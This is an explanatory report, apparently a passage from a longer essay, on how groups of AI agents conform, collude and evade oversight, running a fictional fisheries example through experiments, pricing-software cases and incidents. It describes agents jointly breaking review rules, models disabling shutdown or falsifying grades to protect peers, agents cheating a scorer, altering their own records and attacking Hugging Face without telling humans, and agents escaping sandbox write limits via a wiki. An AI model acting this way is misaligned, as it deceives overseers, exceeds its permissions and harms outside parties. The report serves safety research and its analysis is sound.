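Agents can end up with the same plan even though none proposed it. Anthropic saw this in the matching branch names and simultaneous defections described earlier, and again in conformity tests that gave the agents more freedom. When Anthropic asked agents for short stories on any subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can translate its own code. These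 agents could talk to each other but still chose the same projects and ran into the same problems.

Some similarity was expected because the agents ran on the same model with the same or very similar instructions. Anthropic thinks agents in real use will vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models, but still less than people would. Climate, Food and Ocean might be alike mainly in what they overlook.

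In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of agents often made a bad choice even though their members together knew enough to reject it. Four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also knew facts that the others didn't, and these should have led the group to the better one. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly.

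Anthropic arranged the facts to make the early consensus wrong, so these percentages don't measure how often groups of agents go wrong in general. But the fisheries plan could easily produce a similar arrangement. All three systems would have evidence that closing the coast raises their measures, and perhaps only Food would have evidence that the inland towns have no work for the families. That fact could change the plan only if it mattered to at least one system's goals, and even then the group might never discuss it.

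### Following the majority

Agents can also converge by copying each other. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) simulated groups of up to 1,000 agents in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, later published in *Science Advances* (2026). Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it what all the others currently favoured, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree or follow the majority, as Öz (2026) explains in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

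For nearly all the models, one number described how strongly an agent followed the others. De Marzo and colleagues call it the majority force, *β*. Let *m* be the share of agents that favour option A minus the share that favour option B. An agent then chooses A with probability

*P*(*m*) = (tanh(*βm*) + 1)/2,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. In a group of 50 where 30 agents favour A, *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 0, the agent ignores the others and chooses A half the time. If *β* is 1, it chooses A about 60 percent of the time, which only reproduces the existing split. If *β* is 3, it chooses A 77 percent of the time, so the majority tends to grow. A lasting majority therefore requires a *β* above 1.

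Complete agreement requires a stronger pull. Even when everyone favours A, an agent switches to B with a probability of about *e*^(−2*β*), which is 1.8 percent when *β* is 2. If every agent chooses once, about one will switch in a group of 50 and about 18 in a group of 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues put the threshold value of *β* for full agreement at roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

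Most models also followed the majority less closely in larger groups. The largest group that could agree had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the most tested. All these models are long out of date, but the more capable ones generally reached agreement in larger groups, so newer models may do at least as well.

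The experiment's design made some conformity almost inevitable, because the other agents' choices were the only information an agent had. De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. He also warned that individually harmless agents can settle into harmful patterns purely through conformity. This experiment can't confirm that, because neither option was harmful. Climate, Food and Ocean would have their own reasons to prefer one plan to another, so the majority's choice should influence them less. It might have more influence inside one of the systems, for example if Climate ran hundreds of copies of one model to manage its forests.

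### A rule that two agents could not follow

None of the agents described so far broke a rule. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied whether two agents would come to break one together. In each of ten episodes, both agents complete a task, such as testing a computer program or searching a database, and then judge each other's work. An agent must reject the other's work unless it has read the complete log, a record of every step.

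However, the agents can exchange only about 1,000 characters per episode, while the logs average 5,289, according to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The complete log therefore never arrives, so the rule requires both agents to reject every time.

The pair earns 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. About 87 percent of the work in the tests was correct, so *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that accepting work unseen earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. A pair that obeys the rule can expect 2.6 points per episode, while a pair that always accepts can expect 17.4.

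Luo and colleagues report that, across ten models, both agents accepted unseen work in at least one episode in 93.6 percent of the sequences in the original study. This matches the 94 percent in press accounts. According to Rzeczpospolita, both agents accepted in 66 percent of all episodes, and mutual acceptance became the norm in 79 percent of sequences.

The newspaper also describes how the pairs converged. Gemini-3.7-Flash agents bargained openly in 90 percent of cases, agreeing to both accept because the full log would not fit. GPT-5.6-Luna agents typically converged by imitation (62.5 percent), with one agent accepting and collecting the reward and the other then lowering its standards too. In 68 percent of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agents converged silently, each deciding separately to ignore the rule.

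These correspond roughly to explicit agreement, tacit collusion and correlated behaviour, the three routes to a harmful shared plan. The same incentives produced all three, and which one a pair took depended largely on the model. Searching the messages for an agreement would find most of the Gemini cases but miss most of the Claude ones.

After each episode, agents write a private note that they can read later. Luo and colleagues examined records that Shi and colleagues had released. Before first accepting unseen work, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note that loosened the rule. When an agent that had been rejecting wrote such a note, it accepted in the next episode 64 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent after other notes.

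### Did the game ask for it?

The game gave agents a strong incentive to break the rule. They could not satisfy it, and in about 87 percent of episodes an obedient agent received feedback that it was wrong. Each acceptance also raised the pair's expected reward by 7.4 points, whatever the partner did. Neither agent needed the other's cooperation to gain from breaking the rule, and neither had a reason to return to it. In this respect, the arrangement resembles the fisheries plan more than a price cartel.

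But reward can't be the whole explanation. According to Rzeczpospolita, the researchers also tried rewarding acceptance whether or not the work was correct. An agent that only maximized points should then have accepted every time, yet collusion between Gemini-3.7-Flash agents fell from 72 percent to zero. The newspaper's explanation is that the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so by a higher goal, judging the work correctly. This is a second-hand report about one model, but it fits the private notes, in which agents gave reasons for not following the rule.

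Climate, Food and Ocean would find such justifications easily. If a rule required Food to consult every village before building a fish farm, and the consultations delayed the food supply, Food could reason that nobody had meant the rule to keep people hungry.

A penalty for accepting faulty work may not solve the problem. Luo and colleagues consider a reward of 1 point for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with an extra penalty *λ* for accepting faulty work. If the work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it without checking earns a higher average reward than rejecting it without checking, unless *λ* is greater than (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*). The penalty must exceed about 11 points at *p* = 0.87 and 36 points at *p* = 0.95. The more reliable the agents are, the less they gain by checking each other, so rare serious errors become easier to miss.

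Luo and colleagues therefore trained a model with a reward that depends on the evidence. An agent that accepts work without the complete log loses 1 point, even if the work is correct, while rejecting without the log carries no penalty. With the log, the agent gains 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. In ten test sequences, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted unseen work fell from 65 percent to 1 percent, and the agents did their own tasks about as well as before. A trained agent also followed the rule when paired with an untrained partner, whose behavior did not improve.

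This is encouraging, but all the tests used versions of one game, in which a simple program can check whether the log has arrived. A similar training reward for Climate, Food and Ocean would be much harder to build, because no simple program could check whether Ocean had treated a resettled village fairly.

### After the reward ends

Once two agents are in the habit of approving each other's work, ending the reward for it may not stop them. Joshua Cahyono tested this in *Sticky Collusion*, using a shorter version of the same game in which the agents only check computer programs. He let pairs play until both agents had accepted unseen work in two episodes, and saved 15 of these histories for each of three models. He then resumed each history with something changed. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted unseen work.

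| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward continues** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reward ends, and the agents know it** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **10-point penalty without explanation** | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| **10-point penalty with a message naming the violation** | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| **One new agent, reward ends** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **One new agent, reward continues** | 33% | 79% | 49% |
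| **Both memories blank, reward ends** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Both memories blank, reward continues** | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude at all in ten episodes. The reward is therefore necessary to start the collusion, but the agents' memories can sustain it. Wiping both agents' memories fully stopped the collusion only if the reward had also ended, since agents with wiped memories can learn to collude again. Deleting only part of the memory, such as the private notes or past messages, usually did not stop it.

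The zeros for a new agent are a little misleading because they count only cases where both agents accepted, and the newcomer always rejected when there was no reward. The remaining agent still accepted unseen work in 73 percent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent with DeepSeek and 56 percent with Gemini.

When the reward continued, the remaining agent also helped the collusion return. In 13 of 15 runs with Gemini, both agents accepted in at least two of the next five episodes, compared with 4 of 15 runs between two fresh agents. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from a different model family. Anderson's advice to run monitors on a different family of models may therefore be insufficient if the monitor earns the same rewards as the agents it watches.

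Repairing the channel worked best. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit and planted errors in one agent's work. The other agent accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, compared with none among agents with blank memories. The colluders could evidently still check work, and did so once the rule made sense. Cahyono considers their original shortcut a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule, and is more concerned that it continued after the reward ended. He notes that his figures may overstate how persistent collusion is, because he selected pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes.

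The result complicates one remedy from the theory of repeated games, which is to replace systems often so that they put less weight on future cooperation. If the climate fund replaced Climate while Food and Ocean kept their records, the new system could learn the old arrangement from them, as long as the arrangement remained beneficial. The systems might also have started approving each other's projects without reading the environmental reports because the reports always came too late. In that case, faster reports might do more good than a fine.

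### Accepting an unfair advantage

The agents in Shi's game came to collude over several episodes. In contrast, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents a chance to collude and told them that it was unfair. Each agent played a four-player game, either a bluffing card game or Cleanup, where players pick apples from an orchard that stops producing if nobody cleans the river. The tool on offer was either a private channel to one partner or a private strategic hint for both. An agent could refuse, and the tool worked only if its chosen partner accepted too.

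Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time, often while acknowledging that the tools were unfair. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time. But when Zeng and Rudzicz offered the same tools in neutral words that didn't mention unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel in 58 percent of cases and the hint in 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hint in 49 percent of cases. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offer.

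Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a model that refuses an openly unfair offer may still accept the same capability when nobody describes it as unfair. This is true, but accepting it is less damning in that case, since a private channel can have innocent uses. Claude's refusals weren't a sure sign of fairness either, because it also refused two tools that were available to all players on equal terms.

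The agents had a reason to accept, because they had instructions to maximise their survival and points, and refusing gained them nothing. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed those instructions, acceptance of the hint fell from 100 percent to 14 percent for GPT-4.1 and 24 percent for DeepSeek-R1. However, GPT-4.1 still always accepted the channel, and the eight models with publicly available weights behaved as before. A competitive objective therefore explains part of the behaviour in some models.

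Many accepted hints produced no alliance. GPT-4.1 chose Claude as its partner for 97 percent of the hints it accepted, and Claude turned it down, so only 3 percent of GPT-4.1's offers produced a working alliance. This supports Drexler's point that one refusal can defeat a scheme, although an agent that learned from the refusal could ask someone else. When alliances did form, their members coordinated against the other players and gained a lead. But only four small, older models played these games, and in the card game the hint itself told partners not to challenge each other. The games with the hint therefore test whether agents follow advice as much as whether they choose to collude.

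The effect of wording is probably the most relevant finding for Climate, Food and Ocean. Rehm's agents were likewise much more willing to approve an expulsion when the preview didn't name anyone. Food might refuse a payment for helping to evict fishing families but accept the same money if it were called "coastal transition support".

### Plans that agents don't carry out

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents in simulated workplaces talked about colluding and whether they did harm. Either can happen without the other. The agents had to cooperate on scheduling meetings, dividing up software tasks or transferring hospital patients.

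Nakamura and colleagues measure harm to the joint goal as regret, which is the gap between the best score the whole team could have reached and the score it actually got. Each agent also has its own regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. A pair has an advantage if its members have less regret on average than the rest of the team. For example, suppose five agents score 90 points together when they could have scored 100, so the team's regret is 10. If each member of the pair could have gained only 1 more point and each of the other three could have gained 4, the pair's advantage is 3. (These figures are invented.)

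The researchers then gave two agents a private channel and tested 19 models. The pair's advantage rose in 15 models when the researchers also told the pair to maximise its own combined reward, and in 11 without that instruction. The paper presents the second result as a sign that ordinary agents tend to collude if they have a private channel, but 11 of 19 is weak support. If the channel had no effect, each model would be about as likely to show a rise as a fall, so there would be 11 or more rises about a third of the time, and 15 or more only about 1 percent of the time.

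Even a real advantage might not be a sign of collusion, because two agents that can talk more may simply plan better. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

They also found what they call "collusion on paper", in which agents use their messages to plan collusion but often choose ordinary actions. This can happen because agents coordinate badly or lack the power to carry out the plan. In the hospital, groups with harmful instructions were more successful if they included the agent that controlled shared supplies. Groups of ordinary departments often failed because they had too few options. In the software office, some colluders got in each other's way because they all went for the task that suited them best.

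A monitor should therefore compare messages with actions and focus most on agents that control something the others need. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* adds that someone reading the messages can miss collusion and that signals inside the models may reveal it, though detectors built on instructed collusion only partly recognise spontaneous collusion.

Regret reflects a harm only if the joint score counts that harm. In the earlier choice between two coastal plans, plan B has no regret if the joint score counts only the three systems' measures. If the score also counts human welfare, with a weight of 2, plan A scores 27 and plan B scores 25, so plan B has a regret of 2.

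### Models that protect other models

Some proposals for controlling AI systems rely on one system to report another's failures. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that such a supervisor may protect the system it is supposed to judge. They tested eight models from several companies, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All eight sometimes acted to keep another model from being shut down, even when this conflicted with the task their user had given them. The models introduced errors into their answers, disabled shutdown processes or copied the other model's weights, the numbers that make it up.

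In some tests, one model graded another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes models that appeared to grade accurately when they thought people were watching, but altered the scores otherwise. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting anyone. The information about the grading model's relationship with the other model came from documents in the test environment.

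However, the researchers had placed those documents there and included a threat to the other model, so the setup already suggested a story about rescuing a colleague. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* reports an objection that the models may have recognised the situation as a simulation. It also quotes Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, who thinks the study attributes human motives to models that are "just doing weird things". John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai pointed out that models learn from human writing and that people tend to protect each other, so apparent loyalty may be imitation.

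Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that the name "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed that models sometimes resist the shutdown of another agent, and do so more if the two have worked well together. But the models protected a human employee who might be fired about as much as an AI agent that might be shut down (the difference was not significant). This counts against a special loyalty among AI systems and fits Dickerson's explanation better.

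A supervisor that hides failures is a problem whatever its motive. Suppose Ocean has to report Food's boats whenever they exceed a fishing limit, and the food agency has announced that it will shut Food down after the next violation. Honest reporting would serve Ocean's objective, because overfishing reduces the weight of fish in the sea. If Ocean behaved like the models in these tests, it might still understate the catch, especially after years of successful work with Food. An analysis based only on the systems' objectives would not predict this.

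## Observation: what deployed pricing systems and AI agents have done

Outside experiments, automated systems have also raised prices and harmed customers and companies. The best-measured case is petrol in Germany, where AI software that sets prices became widely available in 2017.

### Petrol stations with pricing software

There is no public list of the German gas stations that use pricing software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which ones used it from how each station set its prices. Germany requires stations to disclose their prices, which gave the researchers a detailed record but also lets pricing software track every competitor's prices.

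*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov's (2023) summary of the study, lists four signs that a station had adopted the software. The station might start to change its price more often each day, react faster to competitors, or respond differently to the price of crude oil or to local weather. For each sign, the researchers found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

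A station might adopt the software because its business is already improving, so comparing its margins (price minus costs) before and after adoption could mislead. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may subsidise the software for all its stations regardless of local conditions. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. The estimate would be wrong if the brands that promoted the software changed their pricing policy in other ways at the same time.

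The effect was much stronger for stations with local competitors than for those without. If the software only helped stations understand their customers, stations without competitors should have gained just as much. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 percent higher where every station had adopted than where none had. In the 2023 version of the study, quoted by Harrington (2024), margins in these markets rose only if all the stations adopted. A 2020 draft by Assad and her colleagues put the increase at 28 percent for markets with two stations, so the size of the effect is less certain than the pattern.

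If a station earns 8 cents on each litre, a 40 percent increase in that margin adds 3.2 cents per litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

Once every station in a market had adopted, each became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut immediately with a cut of its own. It became no more likely to follow a price rise. Fast responses remove the reason to cut prices at all. If a cut earns a station an extra €30 an hour until its competitor reacts, a competitor that checks prices once a day leaves it up to €720. Software that reacts within five minutes leaves it €2.50. (These figures are invented.)

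This pattern fits a collusive strategy of punishing price cuts, but it also fits a simple policy of matching the cheapest station nearby. Assad and colleagues could not see which product a station used or what rules it followed. Clark and Ershov add that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand in the study. The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition between real sellers, but it doesn't prove that the software learned to collude. The programs controlled only the price of fuel, so we can learn little from them about systems that can choose among many kinds of action.

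### Rents and pooled data

Software can also coordinate competitors without learning to collude, if they all give it their private data. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023 claiming that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. Economists call such an arrangement "hub-and-spoke" collusion. The software is the hub, and the landlords, who never need to talk to each other, are the spokes.

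Suppose two neighbouring landlords each have empty flats. Each is tempted to cut the rent first, because neither knows the other's plans. A program that sees both landlords' leases can recommend that each hold out for a higher rent, so each has less reason to fear being undercut.

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, to train its models only on private data at least a year old, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. The government's case ended without a trial on whether the software had raised rents.

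In October 2025, New York passed a law that prohibits landlords from setting rents through software that coordinates between them. California passed one the same month that covers all industries and prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade. Both laws address software that competitors share. They would be much harder to apply to two petrol stations whose separate programs had each learned not to start a price war.

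Such stations would break no law in most countries. Clark and Ershov explain that competition authorities look for communication between companies, because high prices alone don't prove collusion. But when software sets prices, its rules are in the code, which an authority could inspect. It could also test a program in a simulated market before anyone uses it, and flag it if it punishes every price cut. Such tests could give false alarms because, as in the simulated markets, other strategies can produce the same pattern.

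In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested stronger measures to be used if evidence of harm emerged. Companies that broke competition law might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed, and the software's suppliers might also be liable. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities first find out which petrol stations use which software. Separating competitors' data may be the remedy if they share a supplier, but it would achieve nothing if they use different products.

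Climate, Food and Ocean could create a hub of their own by all buying forecasts from one supplier that could see their private plans and bids. The supplier's recommendations might then fit together into a joint plan that none of the three had proposed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Pricing software works within limits its owners set, but in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents left their assigned task and spent several days attacking Hugging Face. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

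OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way, which would have made the task impossible for many agents. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Between July 8 and July 13 they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

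The agent that started the main exchange had concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. For two days they worked mainly on ways to cheat the test. On July 10 some agents turned their attention to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find useful information, and early the next morning one of them found a way to read files on its servers. Hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing to help. Of the 533 agents active in the exchange during this period, over 90 percent joined the attack.

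By the morning of July 12 the agents had reached private databases and code. But many of them, including the attack's main coordinators, had stopped running at about 1:30 that morning. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended these runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

The 90 percent figure may overstate how many agents would attack a company if they had the chance. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, for example, only 4 percent joined the exchange and about 2 percent joined the attack. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to discover the exchange unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually easy to recruit.

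### What united agents with different tasks

The agents had different programs to break into, so one agent's solution was usually no use to another. But the same automated scorer would judge them all. Finding a way to fool it became a common project because it would help every agent whose task was impossible.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the data they were supposed to retrieve, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The investigators did not have time to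 check these classifications carefully.

The agents attacked another company because they were worried about a check that OpenAI's scorer did not make. They could have passed with the answers they already had. Hundreds of agents had repeated the same mistake and acted on it. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) compares them with people who pass on rumours in a disaster, a subject he studied before joining Microsoft's security division. In his view, how well a group coordinates, whether its beliefs are accurate and whether it stays within its authority are separate matters.

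Climate, Food and Ocean might also share an obstacle, such as a regulator that had to approve all their projects. Misleading that regulator could benefit all three, so they would have a reason to cooperate against supervision even if they disagreed about every piece of land.

### Why some agents gave up their own task

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing. Agents volunteered anyway, and some recruited others, looking for agents that had little computing budget left or expected the scorer to disqualify them. One agent agreed to an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. A second agent told the first that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would save hundreds, and the first apparently went ahead. An agent with a very large budget reached the same conclusion about itself: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice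 rational."

A little concern for others is enough to make such a choice rational. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 5 percent chance of passing, and an experiment would reduce this to zero. The experiment has a 10 percent chance of producing information that would raise the chances of 300 other agents by 20 percentage points each. The expected gain is 0.1 × 300 × 0.2 = 6 passes, against a loss of 0.05. The agent should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 1/120 of its own. (The numbers are invented.)

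The agents did not always put the group first. One agent had proposed a series of risky experiments and prepared to run its own experiment. It then estimated that it had little to gain and might fail its task, and it cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting its answer.

Even so, Wijk and colleagues found little sign of free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. The reasoning models in the public-goods game, by contrast, kept most of their tokens. The agents' training to work with other agents might explain the difference, but the investigation did not cover that training. The agents may also have taken each other's requests as instructions.

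This behaviour also weakens the case for preventing collusion by announcing when agents will stop running. In this group, recruiters looked for agents near the end of their runs. Limiting how long Climate runs would therefore not prevent collusion if Climate were willing to help its successors.

### Coordinators, vetoes and mistakes

No one had put any agent in charge. On the second morning, a new agent joined with the same task as the agent that had started the exchange, but a much larger budget. The older agent handed over its notes, and the new one began dividing up the work. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," it reasoned. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of all assignments sent in the exchange while it was active. Many recipients passed parts of their work to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that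 traced back to this coordinator.

It took only a minor part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that first gained control of a server there became one of the attack's coordinators, and agents specialised in different parts of the operation. Simon describes this hierarchy as real but fragile. Coordinators could not force other agents to obey, and there is no sign in the record that they controlled the others' resources.

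The agents also invented rules for sharing equipment. One agent could own a file, and others could ask for a pause or veto a proposed action. In one case a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It checked how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, waited for a veto, and then restored the file, for which the owner later thanked it.

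The rules failed in other cases. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as consent. Another asked for a pause, found that someone had replaced its work anyway, and could not tell whether this was careless or malicious. Agents also predicted technical failures from very little data and sent the group false alarms. One volunteer announced a test and never came back, and the others then warned everyone not to repeat it.

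Another weakness was that any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, which lets a reader check that the same author wrote them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and the investigators counted 429 signed messages by July 13. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

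Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached some goals that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. But the advantage of working as a group may be modest. Anderson cites an Anthropic test in which coordinated groups found about as many software weaknesses as independent agents that processed the same amount of text. He expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where acting on many fronts at once leaves defenders less time to respond.

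### One refusal and no warning

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that attacking an outside company went beyond its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In experiments, pairs of agents have copied each other's rule-breaking in a similar way.

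At least one agent refused to take part because it concluded that another agent was using Hugging Face maliciously. Another kept using stolen access but would not shut down or delete the company's machines. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to private data. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

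None of the agents told a human what was happening. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to contact anyone and did not look for one. The attack did not need any particular agent, so Drexler's point that one refusal can defeat a scheme did not apply.

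The agents put more effort into deceiving the scorer than into deceiving people. At least 20 percent showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of this. They rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, although some put misleading labels on harmful changes to Hugging Face's code.

### How far the investigation can be trusted

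Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. Wijk and colleagues warn that their anecdotes may make the attackers seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were, and they can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them.

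The records cover a little over 90 percent of the activity in the exchange during the main period. The investigation left out earlier incidents in training, which OpenAI says began in May, and everything after July 13. The investigators could not run experiments on the internal model, so they could not test whether its agents would have behaved the same way if their tasks had been possible to complete or if they had been given a clear way to report problems.

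OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, but used OpenAI's models for free in their analysis. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

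The tests also differed from normal use because, as Anderson notes, OpenAI had switched off monitoring and made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests. The attack shows that a large group of agents can form and do real damage without human direction, but we can't infer from it how often this would happen among agents with ordinary safeguards. A supervised Climate system would not be in the same position as these unmonitored agents, although its principals might supervise some of its agents less well than others.

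### A German wiki and a second company

Before the attack on Hugging Face, a separate group of agents, apparently from OpenAI, had communicated through DseWiki, an old German wiki for programmers. Simon reports that people had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade. The agents had timed research tasks and permission to read the internet but not to write on it. They found a way to write anyway, and left about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names. The agents chose these names themselves, so the number of agents may have been quite different from the number of names.

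The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, revealed this on September 4, 2026. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 472*, quotes its finding that the agents asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they also discussed attacking the wiki and impersonating its moderators. The harm was much smaller than at Hugging Face, but agents with separate tasks had again worked together to cheat.

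An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the two incidents were unrelated and that the company had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers soon found traces of agents on other websites. Simon warns against treating the wiki and the Hugging Face attack as independent confirmation of each other, because both groups of agents came from one developer and may have shared training.

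Anderson reports that in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that during its cybersecurity tests Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pressured a volunteer who maintains a piece of public software to accept harmful code. The code could then have spread to the software's users. Separate runs of the model had also coordinated through public code repositories, and some had used accounts that other agents had created.

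Anderson considers this coordination less serious than OpenAI's case. It still makes a peculiarity of one company's models a less likely explanation for the behaviour, though he suspects both companies train their models to work as subagents. It also shows that agents can work together without running at the same time, because an account or file that one agent leaves in a public place can help another later. Ending a run therefore does not necessarily end its influence.

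Anderson also mentions a case in which people did the coordinating. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which the group gave to other Claude agents. Each agent saw only its own small job, so the agents had not colluded. Climate, Food and Ocean could divide the fisheries plan in the same way. One agent might value houses, another book buses and a third cancel fuel contracts, and none would have an obvious reason to object.

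### Do groups of agents become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that groups of agents that form without permission will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they started from. He calls the evidence from the Hugging Face attack mixed.

Part of his argument concerns which agents look for help. An agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 agents have modest goals and 2 percent of them get stuck, while 100 have ambitious goals and half of them get stuck. Then 18 modest agents and 50 ambitious ones look for help, so ambitious agents make up 10 percent of the population but 74 percent of those seeking partners. (The figures are invented.)

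The agents at OpenAI sought each other out after getting stuck, as Anderson's argument predicts. But their goal of passing a test was modest, and they got stuck because many of their tasks were impossible. If 35 percent of the modest agents in the example had impossible tasks, 315 of them would look for help, and ambitious agents would make up only 14 percent of those seeking partners. Anderson expects ambition to matter more as agents become more capable, because only the most ambitious goals will leave them stuck. This assumes people stop giving agents impossible tasks.

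Anderson also suggests, more tentatively, that goals could drift within a group. If agents sometimes acquire new goals, an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason than others to spread it. The Hugging Face attack doesn't support this idea, because the agents' goal remained to pass the test even as their methods escalated from asking for hints to taking over a company's servers. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to limit.

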